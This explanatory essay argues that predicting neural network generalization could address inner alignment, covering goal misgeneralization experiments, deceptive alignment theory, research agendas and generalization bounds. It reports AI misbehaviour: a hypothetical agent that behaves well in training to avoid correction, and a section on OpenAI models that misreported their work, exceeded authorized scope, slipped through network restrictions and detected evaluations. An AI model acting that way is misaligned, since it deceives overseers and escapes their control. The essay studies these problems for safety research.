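# A science of neural network generalization as a route to inner alignment

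## What training leaves undetermined, and the proposal to predict it

Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained AI system to pursue the goal its developers intended, rather than another goal that fits the training data equally well. The problem exists because training checks a system only on the training inputs, so two systems can pass every check and still behave differently on other inputs. Some researchers hope to address this by developing a science of generalization, an account of how neural networks behave on new inputs that is good enough to predict which goal a training process will produce and, eventually, to let developers choose that goal.

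A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts them all a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Training a modern language model takes millions of these steps over billions of parameters. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the network takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and the updates make rewarded actions more likely. Developers often derive that reward from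 human judgments of the model's answers.

Developers don't write a goal into the network at any of these steps. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that the standard alignment methods, including human feedback, work by changing the data the network effectively learns from. Developers directly control only this data, which shapes the network's internal structure, and that structure determines what the network does.

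### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known demonstration of the problem uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and a coin lies at the far right, with deadly obstacles in between. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on any number of them and cannot rely on a memorized route.

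Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they mostly went past the coin and carried on to the end. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the training score could not show which of the two the network had learned.

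Saying that the agents "ignored the coin" slightly overstates the result. An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that cannot see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it a little less often than that. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent, but this could be only because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

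In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in the training data favored color over shape, so the preference must have come from the network's design, the learning algorithm, or both. Inductive bias is the general name for whatever makes a learning process favor one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

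Inductive bias does more than break ties between goals that score equally well in training. In another maze, where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the upper right corner, so that going to the corner no longer earned full reward. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result in a grid game where an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept gathering shields in long episodes after the monsters were gone, even though apples had earned rewards and shields never had. The training data contained the information that separated the two goals, but the agents could score well without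 using it.

Even "the goal the agent learned" can be ambiguous, because different parts of an agent can learn different things. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that picks moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times. So the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor to move right, and neither had learned about the coin.

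### The vocabulary of the problem

Generalization here means how a trained network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. New inputs are in distribution if they resemble the training data and out of distribution if they differ from it systematically. For a network trained on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, a new level with the coin in the same place is in distribution, while one with the coin halfway along is out of distribution.

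Shah and colleagues describe the general case with two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, whose functions both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Inductive bias and chance, such as the random starting values, determine which one training reaches. If training reaches the wrong one, the network may stop functioning in new situations, or it may competently pursue an unintended goal that matched the intended one during training. The second failure is called goal misgeneralization.

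One of their examples shows why the difference matters. An agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and could learn the order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe them. It scored worse than an agent acting at random, which would have finished near zero.

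Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean a description that fits the network's behavior, and they don't require the network to represent the goal internally. This definition is modest and convenient for experiments. Researchers who work with language models mostly measure dispositions, which are tendencies such as deceiving or flattering that recur across situations, and treat them as a testable stand-in for goals.

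The term "inner alignment" originally had a narrower meaning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discussed networks that themselves search through possible plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. It defined inner alignment as the task of matching that objective to the loss or reward used in training, and outer alignment as the task of choosing a loss or reward that captures what people want. Langosco and colleagues note that the CoinRun result does not demonstrate this kind of search. The broader usage covers any trained system that behaves as if it had a goal, whether or not it searches this way.

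Hubinger and colleagues also described deceptive alignment, the case that worries people most, in which a system has a different goal but behaves well in training because it models the training process. Their toy example is a grid with corners A and B. Training rewards reaching A, but the agent's own objective is to reach B as often as possible over five episodes. Training updates its parameters only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training corrects it and it goes to A from then on. If it goes to A in the first two, it avoids correction and can go to B in the remaining three, so an agent that plans ahead does better by behaving well in training.

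For a system to be deceptively aligned, its objective must extend across parameter updates, it must have some model of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues presented this as a hypothetical in 2019, and distinguished whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely.

### Why not just use better data?

Varying the coin's position during training is an obvious remedy for the CoinRun failure, and it works. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became far more likely to go after it. Shah and colleagues stopped the shield-gathering by training on longer episodes.

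But in both cases the researchers had built the ambiguity themselves and knew which correlation to break. Developers of a general-purpose assistant have no list of the correlations they need to break. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training reaches simpler objectives more easily, then ruling out every objective simpler than the intended one gets exponentially harder as the intended one grows more complex, which is a reason to expect a long list. More varied data would also not obviously help against a deceptively aligned system, because such a system already behaves as the developers want during training.

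### The proposal

The alternative is to study how training selects one function over others. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the observation that infinitely many functions match any training set but differ on other inputs. Which one a model learns depends on its inductive biases, which come from the optimizer, the architecture, the order and content of the data, and even how text is split into tokens. If researchers understood how each of these affects what a model learns, they could predict what a training run is likely to produce and change the run accordingly.

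A working science of generalization would let us predict, before any training, that the CoinRun agent will learn to go right, given only a description of the levels, the network and the algorithm. It would also let us predict that the maze agent will follow color over shape and, ideally, how many randomized levels it takes to change each result. Langosco and colleagues suggested that substitute goals will tend to rest on simpler features or bring reward more often than the intended goal. Their results fit this well enough, but the suggestion yields no numbers and is easy to apply after the fact. UK AISI makes the same criticism of explanations of language model failures, most of which are stories that nobody could have used to predict the failure.

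Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare the current practice of training neural networks to industrial chemistry with half the theory missing. Engineers control the ingredients and conditions, and they can forecast a model's loss from its size and data, but they cannot forecast the resulting model's other properties. Because models with equal loss can compute their answers in different ways, and therefore generalize differently, a better forecast of the loss would not be enough to predict those properties.

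The proposal also bets that future AI systems will be neural networks. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn than Agent Foundations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends this assumption as a middle ground. It argues that research that assumes future systems will resemble today's chatbots may not apply to them, while research that assumes only that they will be agents of some kind has too little to work with. The post names inductive bias as the route to inner alignment. A commenter objected that human values would also have to survive a later handover from neural networks to whatever those networks build. The objection is fair, though it applies to most other work on aligning neural networks as well.

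### Where the agenda came from

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that there was no complete theory of what makes a system look aligned on its training data while it optimizes for something else. They offered informal considerations instead, for instance that misaligned objectives outnumber aligned ones, so some of them are probably simpler than any aligned one.

Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 post *Science of Deep Learning* proposed a research program to address this gap. He said many of the ideas were not his own, but he added a set of tests for whether understanding had improved. The first test, which covers most of the program's ambition, is to predict with high accuracy, before training, whether a network will learn a specific property, given only its size, settings, data and compute. One reader replied that this work was among the least useful things an alignment researcher could do. The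 reader argued that large parts of academic machine learning had studied why networks generalize without settling the question, and that any real insight would also speed up AI capabilities. Hobbhahn granted that progress might be slow, but he did not see how to answer the important questions without this work.

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* presented a more mathematical version of the proposal in July 2023. It came out of a meeting between alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same function. The post proposed to understand networks by studying the stages in which their structure forms, as developmental biologists study organisms through their embryos. That October some of the people involved announced Timaeus, a nonprofit research group with a first grant of $142,000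 and an agenda that it credits to Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. In 2024 Timaeus reported that it had verified key predictions of the theory and scaled its techniques to models with billions of parameters. Researchers from Timaeus and the AI Security Institute have since come together in a new organization, Resolution.

### Two wings

People who share this aim pursue it in two quite different ways. Theory-led researchers, including Timaeus and those working on much of the AI Security Institute's agenda, look for the mathematical quantities that determine which solution training settles on. They test these quantities on small networks, where they can verify the answer, and then try to extend them to large ones. This approach is attractive because a correct theory would cover situations that nobody has tested. The difficulty is getting from a statement about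 the geometry of a loss function to a statement about honesty.

The empirical work starts with language models and the traits people care about. In *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, Daniel Tan asks which policies a model tends to learn by default when several would achieve similar loss. His basic method is to fine-tune a model on a narrow training signal, then test it for some broader trait. Each pairing of signal and test measures one aspect of what he calls the model's generalization propensities. With enough pairs, one could draw up something like a personality profile, then see which changes to training, such as filtering the pre-training data, alter it.

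*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is an example of this style of research. The researchers fine-tuned models on conversations with liberal or conservative content, then asked them about other topics. The political shift weakened as the questions moved further from the training topics, but it still affected the models' behavior on a separate test of gender bias. This result is useful and hard to guess beforehand, but it does not establish what would happen with a different model or a different belief.

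Tan avoids the term "inductive bias" for his subject. A reader asked whether existing research under that name deals with much lower-level things than scheming (covertly working toward a hidden aim). Tan agreed that it mostly does, and said he wanted a science that deals directly with high-level traits. He also expected it to be consistent with the theories for simpler phenomena. Whether the two levels can be joined is an open question, and few people are working on it. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, a survey entry that lists Tan's post alongside Timaeus's work, puts the whole area at between 10 and 50 full-time researchers.

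## What the science would have to deliver

To predict what goal a trained network will have, researchers need to know which algorithm it will learn from its data, and then how that algorithm will behave in situations the data did not cover. The second step is easy for the CoinRun agent, because anyone who knows that it learned to move right can work out what it does when the coin moves. For a language model, the second step may be the harder one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect learned programs to behave much of the time like bundles of partial programs and rules of thumb. Researchers with a complete list of those pieces would still not know which of them would determine the model's response to an unfamiliar request.

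Researchers could succeed at one step and not the other. If they find the algorithm a trained network uses, they may be able to predict its behavior without knowing why the training data produced that algorithm. A developer could use those predictions to reject a bad model, but they would be little help in training a better one.

### From data to algorithm

*You Are What You Eat*, the 2025 position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, breaks the route from data to behavior into four structures. Timaeus defines them roughly as follows:

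1. The training data, meaning the statistical patterns in it.
2. The loss landscape, which is the training loss pictured as a surface. Every possible setting of the parameters is a location, and the height there is the loss.
3. Development, the path that the optimizer takes across this surface during training.
4. The internal algorithm that the finished network runs.

The data and the architecture determine the loss landscape. The landscape, the optimizer, and chance determine the path that training takes, and the algorithm at the end of that path determines how the network generalizes. In CoinRun, parameter settings that seek the coin and settings that move right had about equally low loss, and training ended at one that moves right.

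The paper argues for studying the landscape and the path, not just the data developers act on and the behavior they care about. Its reason is that generalization depends on the internal algorithm, which a model's scores on known inputs may not reveal. Tan's fine-tuning approach mostly skips the landscape and the path.

The paper also argues that better data may not be enough. Even if exactly one way of behaving best fits a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, training could still settle on a simpler approximation that fits almost as well. Singular learning theory predicts that a simple solution can be favored over a more accurate one when data is limited. The apple-collecting agents that kept picking up shields may be a small case of this. The prediction is for an idealized Bayesian learner, though, and the paper acknowledges that gradient descent doesn't always find the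 solutions such a learner would favor.

Reinforcement learning makes generalization harder to explain because an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so the network and its training data shape each other. This was already true of the CoinRun agents, and it matters more as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list it as a further challenge that any theory of generalization will have to meet.

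If researchers understood every step well enough, they could work backward from an algorithm that generalizes as intended to a path that leads to it, and then to data that creates such a path. The paper calls this "learning to write", as opposed to the "learning to read" of interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) demonstrates a version of it on a language model with 3 million parameters and on a bracket-matching task. Its mathematics also implies that reweighting the available data cannot produce some internal changes.

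### Five deliverables

The table describes five things a science of generalization might deliver, from weakest to strongest, using CoinRun as the example.

| Deliverable | What researchers could do for CoinRun |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Say, after the test, why the agent ran past the coin |
| Ranking | Say, before training, that moving right is a likelier result than seeking the coin |
| Forecast | Give, before training, a well-calibrated probability that the agent will run past the coin |
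| Design | Choose training levels that produce an agent that seeks the coin |
| Assurance | Show that no level, however unusual, will make the agent ignore a coin it could reach |

An explanation is useful only if it would have ruled out a different result. UK AISI's example of an explanation that fails this test is that a model "latched onto a brittle shortcut", which fits almost any failure.

Even without exact numbers, a ranking could help a developer choose between two training recipes. UK AISI seeks such a ranking when it asks which optimizers and architectures most strongly tilt a network toward helpful or deceptive behavior. But researchers can rank only the outcomes they have thought of. Someone comparing "seek the coin" with "move right" would not have considered a critic that values the end wall.

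A forecast is calibrated if the outcomes it gives a 20 percent chance happen about a fifth of the time. If a tenth of all models turned out deceptive, a forecaster could say "10 percent" every time and be perfectly calibrated, so a useful forecast must also distinguish the training runs that produce deceptive models from those that don't. Even a useful forecast will rarely be certain, because training runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions. UK AISI lists as an open question how much of this variation comes from the random starting values. Calibration is also hard to check at the largest scale, because checking it takes many predictions and developers train few models that large. Forecasters would have to build their track record on small models and then argue that it carries over to the largest ones.

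Developers already design by trial and error, choosing data, testing the result and trying again. Langosco and colleagues fixed their CoinRun agent this way, by moving the coin in a few training levels. A stronger form of design would work on the first full-size run, for reasons known in advance. Good forecasts might achieve most of this without any method for working backward from a desired result to a training recipe. A developer could propose a thousand recipes, forecast the result of each and use the one with the best forecast. However, a search that wide tends to select recipes for which the forecast is too optimistic, so errors that hardly matter in a single forecast could become serious.

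Assurance has to cover rare inputs and failures that a system hides, including deceptive alignment. UK AISI notes that arguments about average behavior give little assurance if an attacker can force a model into a rare, unsafe state. Resolution describes one form of assurance called an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behavior falls to a tolerable level with enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't plan to produce one for them. It hopes instead to prove guarantees that rest on assumptions about the training process, and then to bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

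### Which of these would solve inner alignment

Design is the deliverable that matches the definition of inner alignment. A developer who can specify a disposition, choose data that produces it, and rely on it in new situations has solved the problem in the ordinary sense. If a single failure of the system could do irreversible harm, the developer would also need assurance.

Explanations, rankings and forecasts would help, but they wouldn't be enough. Forecasts would help most, because a developer could use them to stop a bad training run before it starts. But if every recipe gets a bad forecast, the developer knows only to avoid those recipes, not how to train a model safely.

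Researchers in this area don't claim to offer a full solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that understanding how data shapes generalization is necessary for alignment, but concede that the degree of understanding safety requires may be intractable. Wang and Murfet claim to have achieved design, but only in simple experiments. Timaeus wrote that its 2024 results supported the theory in small models but didn't establish that it would make a difference to safety. UK AISI wants forecasts good enough to let developers intervene "before harm is done and before money is spent". Resolution says that a very complete theory of deep learning would trivially solve certain alignment problems, but it isn't aiming for one. It wants more confidence before training than current methods give, and hopes to get this from several lines of research, all of which it says could fail.

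Evan Hubinger suggested a related standard in 2021, under which anyone proposing to train an advanced system would first write a "training story" with two parts. The training goal describes the desired model in mechanistic detail and explains why any model fitting that description would be safe. The training rationale explains why the training process will produce such a model rather than another that meets the same constraints, such as fitting the data. A science of generalization would mainly supply the training rationale.

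Hubinger's example of a training story was that a network trained to classify pictures of cats will learn the visual cues people use. Evidence that image networks often use different cues counts against that story, and he considered it a strength that a training story can turn out to be wrong in this way. He also warned that a rationale based only on inductive bias must be entirely right before training begins, because it includes no way to check during training whether the network is learning the right thing. Even with good forecasts, developers would therefore need to monitor training.

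### A model that failed its tests

A recent case shows what predicting a model's behavior before training it could change. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the company's own testing found more deceptive behavior in this model than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

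This was a reversal. OpenAI had reported that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, stayed within authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and had described alignment improvements ranging from the pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Its methods had evidently worked once. It had also scheduled a launch, which suggests that it did not expect the next model to be worse. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause, so at that point it seems to have lacked even an explanation, the weakest deliverable.

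The tests caught the problem before release, which is a point in favor of the current approach. But they could catch it only after OpenAI had paid for the training. The company could have had an earlier warning from a ranking of the planned recipe against the previous one, and it could have used a forecast of how often the model would exceed its authorization to decide whether to change the recipe or cancel the run.

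Testing a finished model before deciding whether to release it also comes too late to prevent harm during training. Digital Trends reports that in a separate incident, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company stopped the affected training run.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. So developers can recover much of the lost alignment performance without a theory, at least as far as the tests can measure. But OpenAI also found more signs that this model could tell when it was being evaluated, which makes good test results less reassuring and evidence that doesn't come from testing the finished model more valuable.

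### Turning a goal into a measurement

Before anyone can forecast a goal, they need a way to check whether a network has it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger contrasted his 2019 paper's definition, which requires an internal search, with accounts such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. On Dennett's account, a system has a goal if treating it as having one is a good way to predict its behavior.

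Finding the objective that guides such a search would help researchers a great deal in predicting choices the network has not yet faced. But they would have to locate the search inside the network, and some networks that behave as if they had goals may not contain one. Behavior is much easier to measure, but a goal inferred from it may not hold outside the situations tested, as in CoinRun.

Measuring dispositions is a reasonable compromise. A researcher can fix a set of tasks, count how often a model exceeds its instructions, and compare the count with an earlier forecast. A correct forecast would be progress, though it wouldn't show that the model has the intended goal. UK AISI still lists as an open question whether anyone can define a measurable statistic that indicates a concealed goal.

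### Controls without settings

Resolution's launch post concedes that singular learning theory might supply "the knobs", meaning when to intervene in training to influence a model's behavior, without determining what that behavior should be.

Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what the company calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete, but worse at staying within its permitted scope. Jain said the right balance between the two remains hard to find. Even with a precise control for persistence, OpenAI would still have to decide how persistent an agent should be when it meets an obstacle, and the answer might differ between a broken web link and a password prompt.

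Strictly speaking, this doesn't count against the science as a solution to inner alignment, because deciding what a system should do belongs to outer alignment. In practice, inner and outer alignment are hard to separate, since developers express their decisions through training data and rewards, and for advanced work they may be unable to judge which answers deserve a reward. Resolution therefore wants to combine learning theory with scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge unaided. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. A proof might show that debate is safe once the debaters settle into a stable pattern of play, but the proof is useless if practical training never gets them there. Learning theory could help determine whether training reaches that point.

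### The same knowledge improves capabilities

Anyone who can choose training data for its effect on a network can also use that skill to make the network more capable. In their first demonstration, Wang and Murfet reweighted the training data to speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit, a mechanism that helps a language model continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text. Speeding it up improves the model's capability. The same mathematics would apply to a circuit that made a model more honest, if someone could identify one.

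The risk probably differs between deliverables. Design is the most general tool, because a developer can use it to target any trait. A forecast that a model will deceive its users adds less to what the model can do, although it could help a company release a more autonomous product sooner. Resolution says it will publish openly and quickly by default, after reviewing each result for possible misuse. This policy is sensible for individual findings, but it can't fully separate beneficial uses from harmful ones when the finding is a general method for controlling what networks learn.

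## Complexity measures and generalization bounds

Researchers were trying to predict how networks generalize long before anyone proposed predicting their goals. They mostly tried to predict the generalization gap, which is a network's error rate on new data minus its error rate on the training data. The new data come from the same source as the training data, so the gap measures generalization in distribution. A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained network, without test data, that should be lower when the gap is smaller. A generalization bound is a proof that, with high probability, the gap does not exceed some calculable quantity.

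### Networks that memorize random labels

Classical learning theory attributes generalization to limited capacity. If a model can express only a few patterns, it will fit a large training set only when the data contain one of them, so a good fit is evidence that the pattern will hold on new data. The usual bound on the gap between training and test error is roughly √(C/N), where N is the number of training examples and C is the capacity of the whole class of functions the model could represent. One version of C is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Another is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit labels chosen by coin flips.

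*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this explanation by training standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a random label on every training image. An Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100 percent accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78 percent on the test set, chance level. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 percent in training, but it got 85.75 percent of the test images right. Fitting the random labels took only a little longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a network fit 95.2 percent of the random labels.

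The two CIFAR-10 runs had the same architecture, algorithm and amount of data, but one generalization gap was about 14 points and the other about 90. A bound based on a quantity that is equal for both runs must allow a gap of 90, so it cannot explain the gap of 14. This rules out VC dimension and Rademacher complexity as explanations. It also rules out uniform stability, which measures how much the training result could change if one example were replaced, because its definition does not depend on the labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues in reverse that if the class of functions had been simple, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels.

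Regularization, which discourages overfitting by steps such as penalizing large weights, doesn't explain why networks generalize either. Adding a weight penalty and randomly cropping the training images raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75 to 89.05 percent, so most of its ability to generalize didn't depend on them. A plainer network with three hidden layers also fit the true training labels perfectly, but it classified just 52.39 percent of the test images correctly.

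### What the measures compute

Researchers therefore turned from the class of possible networks to the particular network that training finds. Some of their measures use norms, which describe how large the weights are, on the idea that a network with small weights cannot change its output abruptly. The spectral norm of a layer is the most that the layer can stretch any input, and spectral measures multiply these norms across layers. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output and sums these products over all paths.

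Margin-based measures use the network's outputs. The margin on an image is the network's score for the correct category minus its highest score for a wrong one. If the margins on the training images are large, the network will probably label similar new images correctly too.

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the parameters move slightly. A flat minimum is like the floor of a wide valley in the loss landscape. New data shift the landscape a little, and a network in a wide valley should still have low loss.

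PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, turns a similar intuition into a proof. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the training data, the researcher chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over networks. After training, the researcher chooses a second distribution Q, often the trained network with random noise added to its parameters. A standard form of the bound is:

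R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ]

- R(Q) is the average error rate, on new data, of networks drawn from Q.
- R̂(Q) is their average error rate on the training examples.
- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. It is large if training ended at networks to which the prior gave very little probability.
- n is the number of training examples.
- δ is the accepted chance that the training sample is so unlucky that the bound fails, for example 0.05.

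Flatness affects the bound through Q, because in a flat region Q can spread widely without raising the training error, and a wide Q is usually closer to the prior.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples. With δ at 0.05, a divergence of 5,000 would guarantee a gap of at most 22 points. A divergence of 100,000 would guarantee a gap of at most 100 points, which theorists call a vacuous bound because no gap can be larger. The Inception network would reach that divergence if each of its parameters contributed just 0.06, and most bounds for neural networks have been vacuous for similar reasons.

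### Ranking thousands of networks

A vacuous bound might still rank networks correctly by generalization gap, so most empirical tests check rankings. Suppose four networks have gaps of 5, 8, 12 and 15 points, and a measure gives them the values 1, 2, 4 and 3. The measure orders five of the six pairs of networks correctly. Kendall's tau is the number of correct pairs minus the number of incorrect pairs, divided by the total, so here it is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0 and a reversed one −1.

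Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large test of this kind, on more than 40 measures. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repeat runs and a second dataset, of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000 networks. They aimed to stop every run at the same training loss, because otherwise differences in training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalization gap.

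A measure can get a fairly high tau just by tracking a setting such as depth, if deeper networks happen to have smaller generalization gaps. To control for this, Jiang and colleagues also calculated tau among networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results.

| Measure | Tau over all networks | Average tau, one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
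| Spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Margin (inverted) | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Depth only, otherwise guessing | 0.362 | 0.11 |
| True gap with a little noise added | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral measure ordered about three quarters of the pairs incorrectly even though it derives from a proven bound, so a bound can be true without indicating which network generalizes better. The best sharpness measure, which scales each nudge to the size of the parameter, ordered about 74 percent of pairs correctly. When only one setting changed at a time, it scored higher than a slightly noisy copy of the true generalization gap. The path norm's first score is less impressive than it looks because depth alone scores nearly as high, but its second score shows that it captures more than depth.

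Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to this averaging. They argued that if a measure predicts well on average but reliably gets certain comparisons backwards, the theory behind it is missing something. They tested 24 measures on pairs of training configurations that differed in one setting, ran each configuration with ten random seeds, and discarded pairs whose difference in generalization gap was within the noise. This left 1.6 million ranking evaluations. Each measure ordered at least one pair of configurations wrongly with every seed.

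This is a severe standard, because one bad pair of configurations is enough to fail a measure that does well everywhere else. Most measures did well when the training set size changed, but none was reliable across all changes of depth or width. When depth varied on CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance even on average, although Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well there. The two studies used different populations of networks (most networks in the earlier study used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training), so a measure that works on one population may not work on another.

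Several of the same researchers then ran *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020), which invited entrants to submit complexity measures that would predict how well trained models generalize. The organizers scored each measure on how much information it gave about the generalization gap beyond what the training settings already provided. According to rules quoted in a forum thread, *About the weak and strong baselines*, they offered VC dimension as a weak baseline and the true gap plus noise as a strong one, which they expected few entries to beat. The competition didn't solve the problem, and *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026), which proposes another measure, still describes a significant need for measures that track the gap consistently across architectures and datasets.

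### Flat minima in larger models

Sharpness did best in the 2019 test, but it had a known flaw. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by ten and dividing the weights coming out by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. But a nudge of fixed size to an outgoing weight now has ten times the effect, so the minimum looks sharper. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that this rescaling can produce equivalent networks at arbitrarily sharp minima. Researchers responded with adaptive sharpness, which scales each nudge to the size of the weight and so is unaffected by the rescaling.

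Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger, more modern models. Their test was easier than earlier ones because they compared only models with the same architecture and training set. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 percent, the correlation between sharpness and error was near zero or negative. Among 72 models that started from CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and captions, the flatter ones did consistently worse on sketches and other unusual images.

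They also found a likely reason for the earlier successes. Returning to CIFAR-10, they trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers. Sharpness predicted error well among convolutional networks that used the same data augmentation, but not across the whole set. Sharpness tracked the learning rate. High learning rates help when training a convolutional network from scratch, so sharpness looks like a good predictor in that setting. In fine-tuning, high learning rates can destroy useful features from pre-training, and the relationship between sharpness and error reverses.

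Theoretical results also indicate that flatness explains generalization only partly, at best. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied small two-layer networks and found cases where flatness provably implies generalization, and others where some of the flattest networks fail to generalize. In some of the latter cases, algorithms that seek flat minima still generalized, so flatness cannot be the only reason they work.

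*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compared minima reached with different amounts of data. Training on large datasets led to minima that look sharp in the loss landscape of a smaller dataset, but the networks at these minima generalized better than those at any of the flat minima in the experiments. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) makes a similar criticism of many measures besides sharpness.

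### Limits on any possible measure

Perhaps the right measure is still waiting for someone to find it. Two theoretical results limit what it could be.

Most generalization bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means bounding the gap for every function in a set at once. Theorists had hoped to get useful bounds by shrinking the set to the networks that gradient descent actually produces. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed cases where this fails even with the smallest possible set. All the networks in the set have a test error below some tiny ε, but the best bound that uniform convergence can give on the gap is more than 1 − ε, which is vacuous. This happens because a network that is right almost everywhere can still be wrong on nearly all of some other typical-looking sample, and a uniform bound has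 to cover that combination of network and sample too. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), adds that uniform convergence may still work for training with explicit regularization.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), by Gastpar and colleagues, considers a broader class of bounds, those that depend only on the training set and the learned network. It proves that no such bound can be tight for all data distributions and learning algorithms once networks have enough parameters to fit anything. To see the main difficulty, suppose a network fits its training set perfectly. Its predictions on all other inputs might be correct, or the labels on those inputs might be random. The training set and the network are identical in both cases, so the bound has the same value, which must be badly wrong in one of them.

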